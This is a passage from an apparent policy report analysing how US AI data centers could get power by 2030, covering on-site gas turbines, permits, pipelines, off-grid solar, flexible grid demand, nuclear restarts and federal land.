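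Training strained xAI's turbines more than the company had expected. The GPUs' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the changes.

On March 7, 2025, xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for a second site, Colossus 2. By August 22 it had installed 119 chillers with about 200 MW of cooling capacity, which SemiAnalysis considers enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Colossus 2's power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site in July 2025.

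The location changed who decided on the air permit. In Memphis, xAI installed turbines before it had permits for them, and Shelby County, Tennessee, later permitted those at Colossus 1. Mississippi allowed the Southaven turbines to run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they were on trailers and the state classed them as temporary. In March 2026, the state's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

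Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. Federal rules exempt portable engines that stay in one place for less than a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed in January 2026 that this exemption doesn't cover turbines that burn at least 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of fuel an hour. A 16 MW turbine burns roughly 150 million. SpaceXAI, as the company is now known, also faces a possible $6.1 million fine over data center construction in Mississippi and new litigation over gas turbines, according to ServerNews. In Carnegie's model, a 100 MW data center earns $6.1 million in about a day, so a fine of this size would hardly deter a developer, but a court order to shut down turbines would be much more serious.

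Other companies can copy xAI's use of several suppliers and its choice of state, but there are too few trailer-mounted turbines for all of them to rent.

### What Microsoft, Google and others have ordered

The largest technology companies are now following xAI. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity. Chevron accounts for 2.7 GW, and well over 2 GW comes with data centers that Microsoft will lease from companies such as Crusoe. At the Shackelford ratio, 5 GW of generators would power about 3 GW of computing.

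Google had been the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas. It is now installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. In Wyoming, it plans to combine 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells with more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines.

OpenAI is the intended user of the Shackelford site, which was close to opening in September, and of a New Mexico site with 1.3 GW of IT equipment. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. Holbrook and colleagues describe these projects, most of which have yet to run at full scale. Still, the projects show that several frontier developers have found American sites they consider worth building without waiting for the grid.

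### Air permits

Federal law classifies a plant by its potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would release if it ran at full power all year. A simple-cycle plant that could emit 250 tons a year of any one pollutant must go through a full federal review. For a combined-cycle plant, the threshold is 100 tons. The applicant must model the plant's effect on local air, install the best available pollution controls and take public comments. It often must also supply a year of air measurements.

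Gigawatt plants easily exceed these thresholds. At 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, which requires good pollution controls, a 1 GW plant running all year would emit about 966 tons. Spare turbines add to the total unless the owner accepts an enforceable limit on their use. The thresholds are also lower where the air is already polluted. In Dallas and Houston the threshold for nitrogen oxides is 25 tons, which a 26 MW plant would reach at the same emission rate.

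Some developers have tried to stay just below the 250-ton threshold. The developer of Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site for OpenAI, applied in November 2025 for two separate turbine plants. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9 tons. State officials decided nobody could enforce a cap so close to the threshold, and the developer lowered the cap on each plant to 245 tons. After 7,155 public comments, the state agreed to hold a hearing. The developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which it expects to emit about 37 tons a year.

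Fuel cells are the developers' main answer to the permit problem. In Texas, officials approved a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in 26 days for a fee of $900. The applicant didn't need a customer, a gas contract or financing, so the permit is weak evidence that the plant will be built. Fuel cells also don't guarantee approval elsewhere. New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the permit process for Project Jupiter in August 2026 and refused in September to let it resume.

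### Pipelines and the price of gas

The United States produces plenty of natural gas, but the pipeline near a data center may have no firm capacity to spare. The planned Nexus Hubbard campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, about a seventh of the 5,230 MW covered by its pending air permit.

A new pipeline can take longer to complete than the power plant it supplies. Project Jupiter was due to receive gas on August 15, 2026, but by that date its pipeline still had no approved route. The builder now promises service in February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues think April or May is more likely, with enough gas for the full 2.45 GW plant by mid-2028.

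Developers can avoid much of this delay by building in Texas, where a pipeline that stays within the state needs approval from the Texas Railroad Commission but no federal certificate. Crusoe applied to build its own line to the Abilene campus, and another Texas developer has budgeted $120 million for 31 miles of pipe. The builder of a private line cannot use eminent domain, so one unwilling landowner can force it to change the route. Trucks can bring compressed gas to a site until the pipeline opens.

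An on-site plant also exposes its owner to the price of gas. A simple-cycle turbine uses roughly 8,500 to 10,000 BTU per kilowatt-hour, so each $1 increase per million BTU adds about one cent per kilowatt-hour. In Carnegie's model, a year's delay costs as much as a lifetime increase of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The price of gas would therefore have to rise by at least $9 per million BTU and stay that high to cancel the benefit of opening a year earlier. A site that later connects to the grid can also stop burning gas for most of the year.

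### Running without the grid

Power swings are harder to manage at an off-grid data center than on the grid, where thousands of generators share them. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, by Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), explains why developers pair turbines with batteries. Gas turbines take 1 to 10 seconds to adjust their output, while lithium-ion batteries take about a tenth of a second. In simulations, the combination could reliably run a data center before it had a grid connection. Developers can also program the GPUs to limit how fast their power draw changes.

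The pollution controls built into modern turbines work well only above about half of full output, or 35% with upgrades. If training pauses and demand falls below that level, emissions rise sharply. During a short circuit, an engine or turbine can briefly supply five to ten times its normal current, which trips the circuit breakers. Batteries and fuel cells supply at most about twice their normal current, so a site that relies on them may need extra rotating machines to trip the breakers.

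Fuel cells also need help with sudden changes in demand. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would require about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, devices that store and release energy quickly. The largest existing supercapacitor installation has 58 MW. Bloom has said its cells can handle changing loads without additional equipment, but nobody has tested that claim on a plant of this size.

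An off-grid campus can start without the large transformers that delay grid connections, because its generators can feed the buildings at a lower voltage. Ghosh and colleagues think a developer who orders carefully could have the first stage running in about 24 months. On-site plants still need switchgear and smaller transformers, and Holbrook and colleagues expect this equipment to cause more of the delays as generator orders grow.

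### Emissions and neighbors' objections

Catalytic filters remove much of the nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust but no carbon dioxide. The EPA's new standard effectively requires them on large turbines that run constantly. Burning a million BTU of gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide, so a 1 GW simple-cycle plant at full output would emit 4 to 5 million metric tons a year. Fuel cells with the same output would emit around 3 million. Developers usually say the plants are temporary, which is true only if the grid connection arrives and they then use it. Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM, the regional grid.

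Neighbors object even to small and relatively clean plants. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed the air permit for 73 MW of fuel cells at an Amazon data center. Martucci (2026) lists local opposition among the threats to high-profile projects, along with shortages of skilled labor and equipment, in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. Cleaner equipment resolves complaints about smoke, but not those about noise, water or the data center itself.

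Permit rules, pipeline access and local opposition vary greatly from state to state, so a developer who runs into trouble in Tennessee or New Mexico can try Mississippi or Texas before looking abroad. Moving to the Persian Gulf would avoid American permits, but the developer would still face GE Vernova's queue for gas turbines, which now includes customers in Qatar.

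## Solar power with batteries, and cutting demand at peak hours

A solar site with batteries needs no gas turbine or pipeline, and a data center that cuts its demand at peak hours can run on power plants that already exist. Either could help make up for a slow grid. Premise 3 of the necessity claim is that nothing in the United States can do so in time. The case for both rests mostly on modeling, because AI developers have tried them only on a small scale.

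### Four ways to power a training site

Newkirk and colleagues modeled a data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. At each location, they compared a grid connection with three off-grid systems, one using gas turbines with diesel backup and two using solar panels and batteries. One solar design converts the panels' direct current (DC) to the alternating current (AC) that the grid uses, while the other distributes DC across the campus. Panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, so the all-DC design needs no inverters and wastes less electricity. It costs an average of 18% less than the AC design, or about 9 cents less per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

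The model calculates the site's demand hour by hour, using measurements of H100 servers during training and data on local weather, which determines the cooling load. It then searches for the cheapest set of equipment that meets all demand in at least 99% of the year's hours. In the solar designs, the panels supply the data center first and any surplus charges the batteries, which supply power when sunlight is too weak. The owner replaces the batteries once, in year 13.

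This gives a levelized cost, which is the present value of all energy costs divided by the present value of the electricity delivered, discounted at 7% a year. The grid usually wins on this measure. Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that the developer loses before the site opens:

speed-adjusted cost = (present value of energy costs + present value of lost computing) ÷ present value of electricity delivered

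They value lost computing at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the market price of renting an H100 in May 2025. They assume that a solar site takes two years to open and a gas plant four, while a grid connection takes 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state.

When the cost includes delay, all-DC solar is the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid is cheapest in the other 15%. If gas plants take only three years, solar is still cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in about 35%, and the grid in 9%. The locations where gas is cheapest are mostly in cloudy areas such as the upper Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest.

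### A worked example in West Texas

In the Permian Basin of West Texas, the all-DC system delivers electricity for 27 cents per kWh and the AC system for 33 cents. The difference is worth $570 million over the site's life, which implies an average draw of about 100 MW. At $2.40 an hour each, 100,000 chips would earn $2.1 billion a year. Losing two years of that income would add 43 cents to the cost of each kWh the site later uses.

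The table applies the same formula to the other options. For the grid, it uses the study's Houston price of 5.5 cents and East Texas wait of three years.

| Option | Wait | Energy, cents per kWh | Lost computing, cents per kWh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-DC solar with batteries | 2 years | 27 | 43 | 70 |
| AC solar with batteries | 2 years | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Grid | 3 years | 6 | 67 | 73 |
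| Gas, faster delivery | 3 years | Not included | 67 | Over 67 |
| Gas, baseline | 4 years | Not included | 95 | Over 95 |

All-DC solar beats the grid even though its electricity costs about five times as much. A gas plant that takes four years would lose to both even if its turbines and fuel were free. One that takes three years could beat solar only if its electricity cost no more than about 2 cents per kWh, and in this model the fuel alone costs more than that unless gas is below $2 per million BTU.

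Solar's lead over the grid is only 3 cents. A delay of less than two months in building the solar site would erase it, as would a 12% rise in the cost of the system, which import duties on panels or batteries could cause. If the grid connection took 2.5 years, the time Song and colleagues give for Dallas, the grid's total would fall to about 60 cents, well below solar's.

### The assumptions behind the 85%

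The result depends most on the value of lost computing. At the median location, all-DC solar beats the grid only if a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61. Newkirk and colleagues consider $2.40 a minimum, because an owner could rent out a chip for that much. But they count all the rent from the waiting period as a loss, as if the developer had already bought the chips and left them idle. Carnegie's model mostly counts the cost of receiving profits later, and its figure for a one-year delay, scaled to this site, is about $0.80 per GPU-hour. At that value, the grid would beat solar in most of the country, except the sunniest areas.

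The two-year construction time matters almost as much. Newkirk and colleagues took it from an earlier study of off-grid solar and checked it with industry experts, since nobody had built a site of this kind at scale. They based the wait for a grid connection on how long power plants wait, which may differ from how long data centers wait. They also left out the cost of grid upgrades that a large new customer may require, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

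The all-DC design also relies on equipment that manufacturers do not yet make in quantity. Some of the devices needed to protect it from short circuits are not yet on the market, and most electricians know only AC systems. A developer who chose the AC design for the West Texas site would pay 76 cents, which is more than a grid connection would cost.

The 85% figure is a share of land area, so an empty stretch of Nevada counts as much as an equally large county full of data centers. This matters little to a company planning a frontier training site, because it needs only one good location.

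### Winter, land and equipment

The cost of off-grid solar depends more on the worst weather than on the average, because the system has to power the data center through its longest cloudy spell. Newkirk and colleagues found that cost tracks sunlight over the five darkest consecutive days far more closely than annual sunlight. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California can get the same amount of sunlight in a year, yet electricity costs 21 cents per kWh at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site. They sized most of their systems for a typical year, and using actual weather from 2010 to 2023 raised the cost by about 4.5% at the median site.

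*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) also identifies seasonal variation as an obstacle, and considers both hydrogen and batteries for storage. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, summarizes an industry report that found a decisive shift toward gas for off-grid sites. According to that report, hyperscale AI needs power 99.999% of the time, which solar and wind cannot provide without much extra capacity and storage.

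Training probably doesn't need that much reliability. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that raising availability from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kWh in computing. That is more than it costs in every American climate zone they tested except Seattle's. Raising availability to 99.9% was not worth the cost anywhere they tested.

A gigawatt site would need a lot of land. If its average draw is the same share of its peak as in the West Texas example, it would use about 18 GWh a day. The Southwest gets around six hours of full sun a day, so the site would need about 3 GW of panels before allowing for losses or bad weather. At the density Newkirk and colleagues assume, these would cover about 50 square kilometers. Epoch AI assumes more space per panel, which gives about 90 square kilometers, one and a half times the area of Manhattan.

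The US has plenty of land with strong enough sun, about 1.5 million square kilometers by Epoch AI's count, and the price of land hardly affects the cost of the electricity. But buying the land and getting permission to build could take much longer than two years, and Newkirk and colleagues did not model that delay.

Enough batteries could be harder to find. Running the same site for 14 hours without sun would take about 11 GWh of storage. Epoch AI estimates that American battery capacity grew by roughly 20 GW between 2024 and 2025. If those batteries can run for four hours at full power, they store 80 GWh, so a gigawatt site would need about a seventh of a year's additions to get through one night.

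Panel supply is less of a problem. By mid-2025, American factories could make 55 GW of panels a year, more than the roughly 40 GW the country installed in 2024. Epoch AI thinks federal policy could stop installations from growing beyond the 2024 rate, and Newkirk and colleagues warn that trade disputes could delay supplies of panels and battery materials. Even at the 2024 rate, the country would install 200 GW of solar in five years. Epoch AI counts this as only about 40 GW of data center capacity because solar output is low at night and in bad weather.

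### Off-grid solar so far

The earlier study that supplied the two-year estimate took the more conventional approach of adding gas generators as backup. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, the authors' summary of the study in North American Clean Energy, estimates that the Southwest has room for over 1,200 GW of data centers powered this way, and singles out West Texas, where 95% of the land is private. Getting 90% of the electricity from solar would cost 2.3 cents more per kWh than using gas alone, while getting 44% from solar would cost nearly the same as gas.

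They think a developer with quick approvals could finish in 12 to 18 months. The original report, as Epoch AI quotes it, gives one to two years to acquire the site and permits and another one to two years to build, or two to four years in total unless the stages overlap. The study is also better evidence of how much land is available than of how much companies could build by 2030. One of its authors works for Scale Microgrids, which develops this kind of system.

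Gas backup solves the winter problem but brings back part of the equipment problem. During a long cloudy spell, the generators must power almost the entire data center, so a site that gets 90% of its energy from the sun needs nearly as many generators as one that runs on gas alone. The solar site does burn much less gas, and it can use cheaper, less efficient generators.

In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data center powered mainly by solar. The developer Crusoe has worked with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos on an off-grid solar system, which Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes as suitable for smaller data centers. The research firm Cleanview later counted 59 data centers, with about 90 GW of combined capacity, whose developers plan to generate their own power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the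 vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) lists gas turbines, generators and fuel cells as typical sources for these sites. Developers who care most about speed have so far chosen gas, even in Texas, where the model's results favor solar.

Off-grid solar is therefore a plausible option in the US for sites of about 100 MW, but it is unproven for a gigawatt campus. By itself, it does little to refute premise 3.

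### Using the grid outside peak hours

Flexible demand needs far less new equipment. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta et al., 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much new demand the existing system could serve if the new customers cut their use when the grid was short. The study used nine years of hourly demand data for 22 grid areas, which together account for 95% of the country's peak. It took each area's highest summer and winter peaks as the most the system could serve in each season. It then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above those limits as power the new customers would have to give up.

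The researchers found the headroom at each level of flexibility by raising the new load until cuts to that load reached a set share of its annual energy.

| Energy cut over the year | New load the system could serve | Hours with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

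A 1 GW data center that gives up 0.25% of its annual energy loses 21.9 GWh, the same as shutting down completely for 22 hours. Spread over 85 hours, this is an average cut of about a quarter. In 88% of the affected hours, the new customers could keep using at least half their normal power. If they gave up 0.5% of their energy, PJM would have the most room for them, with 18 GW, followed by MISO with 15 GW and ERCOT and SPP with 10 GW each.

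The study tests only whether total demand stays below past peaks. It doesn't account for the limits of individual transmission lines, so a data center could avoid the regional peak and still overload the line that serves it. It also leaves out how quickly power plants can start and change output. On grids with a lot of wind and solar, the riskiest hours may fall outside the peak. Norris and colleagues note these gaps and say their figures are not an accurate estimate of the load the system could add. They may also have underestimated the headroom, since planners keep reserves above the highest peak on record.

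### How deep the cuts would be

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) tested the idea in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, using a more detailed model from EPRI. The model divides the country into 16 regions and calculates for each hour which plants run, how batteries charge and discharge, and how much power flows between regions. They kept the power plants of 2024, added between 10 and 150 GW of constant demand, and used the model to place that demand wherever it would cause the fewest cuts.

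The first 10 GW of new demand required no cuts, mainly because batteries in California, Texas and the mountain states could shift their output to the critical hour. At 50 GW, cuts were below 0.1% of the new customers' annual energy, and no region needed them for more than 20 hours a year or more than eight hours at a time. At 100 GW, cuts averaged 146 hours a year, and the longest lasted 43 hours.

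These totals are close to those of Norris and colleagues, but the individual cuts were severe. With 50 GW of new load, 14 of the 16 regions had at least one hour in which data centers had to give up more than 90% of their power. This is compatible with the Duke result that most hours leave at least half the load running, because the worst hours are few. A data center still has to be ready for them, either by being able to shut down or by having enough generators or batteries to power almost the whole site.

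The planned locations of data centers make the problem worse. EPRI expects about 49 GW of new data center load between 2024 and 2030, including about 13 GW in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. Johnson and colleagues would place less than 4 GW there. If developers build where they have announced and no new power plants are added, data centers in that region would have their power reduced during more than 550 hours a year and lose about 2% of their energy. Data centers in five other regions, including Texas, would lose more than 0.1%.

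If the grid falls 45 to 72 GW short by 2030, the 50 GW in the EPRI model would cover all of the lower figure and about 70% of the higher one. This assumes that new plants serve the growth in everyone else's demand and that companies put data centers where the grid has spare capacity. Johnson and colleagues call their results upper bounds because the model omits some local constraints. Even so, flexible demand could free up tens of gigawatts at existing plants, which makes it a stronger objection to premise 3 than solar. Other customers would bear part of the cost, since older coal and gas plants would run more. Compared with a case where companies could build new plants, wholesale electricity without them would cost 4% more at 75 GW of added load and 28% more at 150 GW.

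Neither study represents individual transmission lines. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) models them on a standard test network with three data centers. Delaying work that could wait let the network support 21% more data center capacity, while moving users' requests between sites added only 5%. Doing both raised capacity by 34%, from 4,635 to 6,232 MW, without new lines. The result suggests that flexibility can still help when transmission lines are the constraint, though a test network is not a real grid. Training benefits mainly from delay, the more effective method.

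### Pausing or slowing a training run

A training run can stop at a saved state, or checkpoint, and resume when power returns or continue at another data center, as Long and Lee explain in *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a Goldman Sachs analysis. Developers already use checkpoints to recover from chip failures, which can halt an entire run.

Pausing training when demand peaks would cost far less than waiting another year to open a site. In the EPRI model's 50 GW case, no region needs more than 20 hours of cuts a year. If all 20 hours fell within a 100-day training run and training stopped completely each time, the run would finish less than 1% later. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose $4.8 million worth of computing, compared with $2.1 billion from a year's delay.

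For smaller cuts, the operator can slow the chips instead of stopping them. Meta projects that chips lose only 5% of their performance when they run on about 17% less power, which suggests that moderate cuts would barely delay a run. The operator has to slow all the chips together, because the slowest ones hold up the rest. A company that also runs experiments at the site can pause those first and leave the main run alone.

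Stopping too quickly can disturb the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand can change by tens or hundreds of megawatts per second when thousands of chips start a job or enter a checkpoint together. The operator therefore needs advance notice and a gradual shutdown, or batteries to smooth the change. Under SPP's limit on how fast demand can change, a 1 GW site would need 50 minutes to shut down, the same as to start up.

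Batteries can also keep training running during a cut. Eight hours of storage for a 1 GW data center is 8 GWh, which is enough for the longest cut in the EPRI model's 50 GW case and less than an off-grid solar site needs for a single night. Diesel generators could also do this where air permits allow. Johnson and colleagues point out that equipment used for a few hours a year is very expensive per kWh, and that a rush to buy generators would add to the shortages that flexible demand is supposed to avoid.

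### Trials

The startup Emerald AI, which has worked with Oracle and Nvidia, makes software that slows or postpones computing jobs when the grid is short of power. In a field test in Phoenix, Arizona, it cut power use at an operating AI data center by 25% for three hours. Johnson and colleagues contrast this result with the much deeper cuts their model requires. The 25% cut matches the average in the Duke study's 0.25% case but is far below 90%.

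Google has more experience running such programs. Norris and colleagues report that it has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, but they don't say how large the cuts were. Google has since agreed to do the same in Indiana and Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. EPRI started a project in 2024 to demonstrate flexible data centers in real electricity markets.

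Cryptocurrency miners have made the deepest cuts. One company in Texas has at times reduced its demand by 95% during peaks, and in one month it earned more from doing so than from mining Bitcoin. This shows that a large computing site can cut almost all its demand on request. Miners have no users waiting for answers, so their example is more relevant to training than to serving, though they also have no long training run to interrupt.

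Grid operators also worry about data centers that leave the grid without being asked. PJM (2026) puts the sudden drop in demand in July 2026 at nearly 3.9 GW, compared with about 1.5 GW in a similar event two years earlier. On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve rules that would require data centers to stay connected through such disturbances. A flexible data center would have to cut its demand when the operator asks, and also keep its demand steady during faults that could cause its protective equipment to disconnect it from the grid.

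### The dispute over compulsory cuts in PJM

Under PJM's first proposal, in 2025, data centers could avoid paying for capacity if they agreed to lose power before other customers in an emergency. PJM would make these cuts compulsory if too few volunteered. Epoch AI reports that data center companies complained they would get worse service than existing customers, who faced no such obligation, and that utilities argued PJM had no authority to create what amounted to a new class of retail service.

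In July 2026, PJM's board again proposed cutting power to large customers that lack matching new generation, and it paired the plan with a special auction to buy more generating capacity, as Howland reports in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (2026).

FERC blocked both parts. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), it froze the auction, then ten days later, in October, blocked all but two small pieces of the plan for the cuts. FERC's objection about the states' authority resembles the utilities' complaint from the year before.

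The decision spared data centers a burden but also removed an option. Marcellus Drilling News describes the plan as a way for new data centers to connect without bringing new power supply, as long as they accepted being cut off first. A developer in a hurry might have welcomed those terms, since losing 20 or even 100 hours of computing a year is a much smaller loss than a long wait for firm service. FERC did not find that flexible demand was unworkable, and it has asked PJM for similar voluntary services.

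Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI want a voluntary system. They belong to the AI Energy Management Alliance, which started in September 2026 and seeks faster connections for data centers that make verifiable promises to cut demand. The alliance claims flexibility could make room for about 100 GW on the existing grid, roughly twice the total that Johnson and colleagues consider practical even with ideal siting.

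The alliance also wants grid operators to define each data center's obligations before it connects. Johnson and colleagues recommend that contracts specify how deep, how frequent and how long the cuts can be, because a limit on annual energy alone permits very different kinds of cuts. A contract that allowed cuts of 0.25% of annual energy could mean 175 hours a year at one-eighth less power, which would hardly affect a training run, or a single 22-hour blackout.

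## Nuclear power and federal land

Nuclear plants and federal land are the last two domestic options that premise 3 of the necessity claim must rule out. A nuclear plant is a nearly ideal source of firm power. Federal land doesn't produce power, but supporters of using it hope developers can build there sooner.

### Contracts with running reactors

Several of the largest nuclear deals by technology companies are for plants that already supply the grid. In June 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois, about 1,100 MW, for 20 years. These deals give the buyers firm power and the owners a steady income, but the plants generate no more than before. If Amazon's new data centers take 1,920 MW from Susquehanna, PJM, the regional grid operator, needs the same amount from other sources for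 everyone else.

The Institute for Progress suggested in 2024 that new AI data centers could use some existing nuclear capacity in the near term. That can work for one developer, but it doesn't reduce a national shortage.

A contract preserves capacity if the plant would otherwise have closed. In 2021, more than 10 GW of reactors were either due to close early or at risk of it, according to CSIS. CSIS now considers the era of closures for economic reasons over. Some contracts also pay for new capacity. Meta's January 2026 agreement with the power company Vistra covers 2,176 MW from running reactors and 433 MW of planned increases in output, so about 17% of the total is new.

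### More power from the same reactors

An uprate is an increase in a reactor's licensed output. The smallest uprates, of up to 2%, come from measuring the flow of water more accurately, which lets the operator run closer to the reactor's limit. Uprates of up to 20% usually require larger pumps, turbines or generators. Owners install this equipment when they shut the reactor down to refuel, every 18 to 24 months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, must approve each uprate.

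CSIS reports that the power company Constellation is spending $800 million to add 135 MW of capacity at two Illinois nuclear plants. Such upgrades, called uprates, cost about $5,900 per kilowatt in this case, roughly three times the price of an on-site gas turbine, although the reactor's fuel costs less. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, estimates that uprates could add more than 3 GW nationally. Owners are unlikely to finish all of them by 2030. Meta and Vistra, for example, expect to complete theirs by 2034.

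### Three reactors that could restart

A closed reactor already has a building, a cooling system and a grid connection, so restarting one takes far less time than building a new one. CSIS identifies three candidates for restart and considers every other retired American reactor too far into decommissioning to restart.

| Reactor | Capacity | Main buyer | Status or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | Rural electric cooperatives | Fuel loaded, not running on November 30, 2026 |
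| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Microsoft | 2027, a target Constellation set in 2025 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 600 MW | Google | Early 2029, a target NextEra set in 2025 |

Constellation has renamed Three Mile Island Unit 1 the Crane Clean Energy Center. The partial meltdown in 1979 occurred at Unit 2, a separate reactor.

Palisades is the furthest along, but its schedule has slipped repeatedly. It closed in May 2022, and in early 2025 CSIS thought it might return as early as that October. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but announced on September 21 that it had stopped because a fuel assembly had tilted after a machine set it in place.

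In late October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited the Palisades plant and predicted a restart as soon as the end of November (Carmody and Smith, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026). Holtec's statement that week gave no date (EconoTimes, *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright’s Forecast*, 2026). By November 30, workers had loaded the fuel and put the reactor's lid back on, and the plant was in cold shutdown (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). In cold shutdown, the reactor is off and its cooling water is below boiling point. Holtec still has to heat the plant, test it and start the nuclear reaction.

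Palisades is more than a year behind its earliest restart date, even though it had been closed for less than five years. If the other two restarts were delayed by the same amount, both reactors would be running before the end of 2030.

### New reactors

The newest large reactors in the United States are Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which together produce about 2.2 GW. Georgia Power and its partners applied for a license in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. They expected the reactors to start in 2016 and 2017, but the first entered service in July 2023 and the second in April 2024. The cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt.

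Part of the overrun came from problems that a second project might avoid. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, suppliers had little recent experience, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. A new project could use the finished design. But Unit 3 took more than ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. A company that already had a license, started construction in January 2027 and built twice as fast would finish in early 2032.

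Even if licensing took no time, a large reactor started now wouldn't open before 2030. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, compared with almost four years for Vogtle. CSIS thinks new large reactors are increasingly possible but not certain, and sees data center clusters of up to 5 GW as natural customers.

Small reactors could arrive slightly earlier, but each adds little power. TerraPower is building a 345 MW reactor in Wyoming, and Kairos Power plans a 50 MW reactor in Tennessee to supply Google's data centers through the local grid. Both companies have aimed for 2030. The NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's construction application in less than two years, but TerraPower also needs an operating license.

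These are the first commercial reactors of their kind, and CSIS expects a period of operating problems and design changes before companies build them in large numbers. It doesn't expect them to contribute significantly to the national supply until the mid-2030s. Cost can also stop a small-reactor project. NuScale planned a plant at Idaho National Laboratory, but its expected power price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and the project ended in November 2023. The site is now part of the land that the federal government is offering to AI developers, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*.

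### How much nuclear power could arrive by the end of 2030

The low case below includes Palisades, Three Mile Island and Constellation's Illinois uprates. The high case adds Duane Arnold, every uprate the Nuclear Energy Institute considers possible, and the TerraPower and Kairos reactors.

| Source | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 1,635 MW | 2,235 MW |
| Uprates | 135 MW | 3,000 MW |
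| New reactors | 0 MW | 395 MW |
| Total | 1,770 MW | 5,630 MW |

In the high case, which is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, all three restarts and a third of the possible uprates would add about 3.2 GW, or 3.1 GW of accredited capacity at PJM's 96% rating. That would cover roughly 4–7% of a grid shortfall of 45 to 72 GW. The effect would be smaller if SemiAnalysis already counted some of the restarts in its forecast of new power plants, on which the shortfall estimate is based, as it may have.

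A few hundred megawatts of nuclear power can still be valuable to one developer, but the three restarts together could supply fewer than two campuses the size of New Carlisle.

### The idea of special zones

The case for federal land starts with the size of the largest training sites. IFP argued in 2024 that the United States would need to build 5 GW clusters within five years to stay at the forefront of AI. It cited ten-year delays for new transmission lines and grid connections and concluded that developers should generate power on site. They would start with gas turbines, ideally with carbon capture, and add small reactors and geothermal plants within a few years.

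The Institute for Progress later proposed "special compute zones", areas where the federal government would speed up environmental reviews and help finance new power sources. In return, developers would have to better protect their AI models against theft. The zones could help developers whose projects need federal approval. But most of the time savings would come from avoiding the grid, which a developer can already do on private land in Texas.

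### Two executive orders

President Joe Biden adopted part of this approach on January 14, 2025. He ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to identify at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The companies would pay for the projects and bring enough new clean power to run them. Biden wanted construction to begin by the start of 2026 and the sites to be fully operational by the end of 2027.

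President Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with one on data center permits. The new order covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. Trump kept the plan to lease federal land but dropped the requirement for clean power, which made it easier for developers to use gas.

He also told agencies to make more use of categorical exclusions, which let them skip a detailed assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act for types of projects they have decided normally have no significant environmental effect. A large gas plant beside a multi-gigawatt data center is hard to fit into such a category, and opponents could challenge an exclusion in court.

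### What has happened at the four sites

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and chose four of them in July. It aimed to break ground by the end of 2025 and have data centers operating by the end of 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. The department said in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* that it could select partners by the end of 2025.

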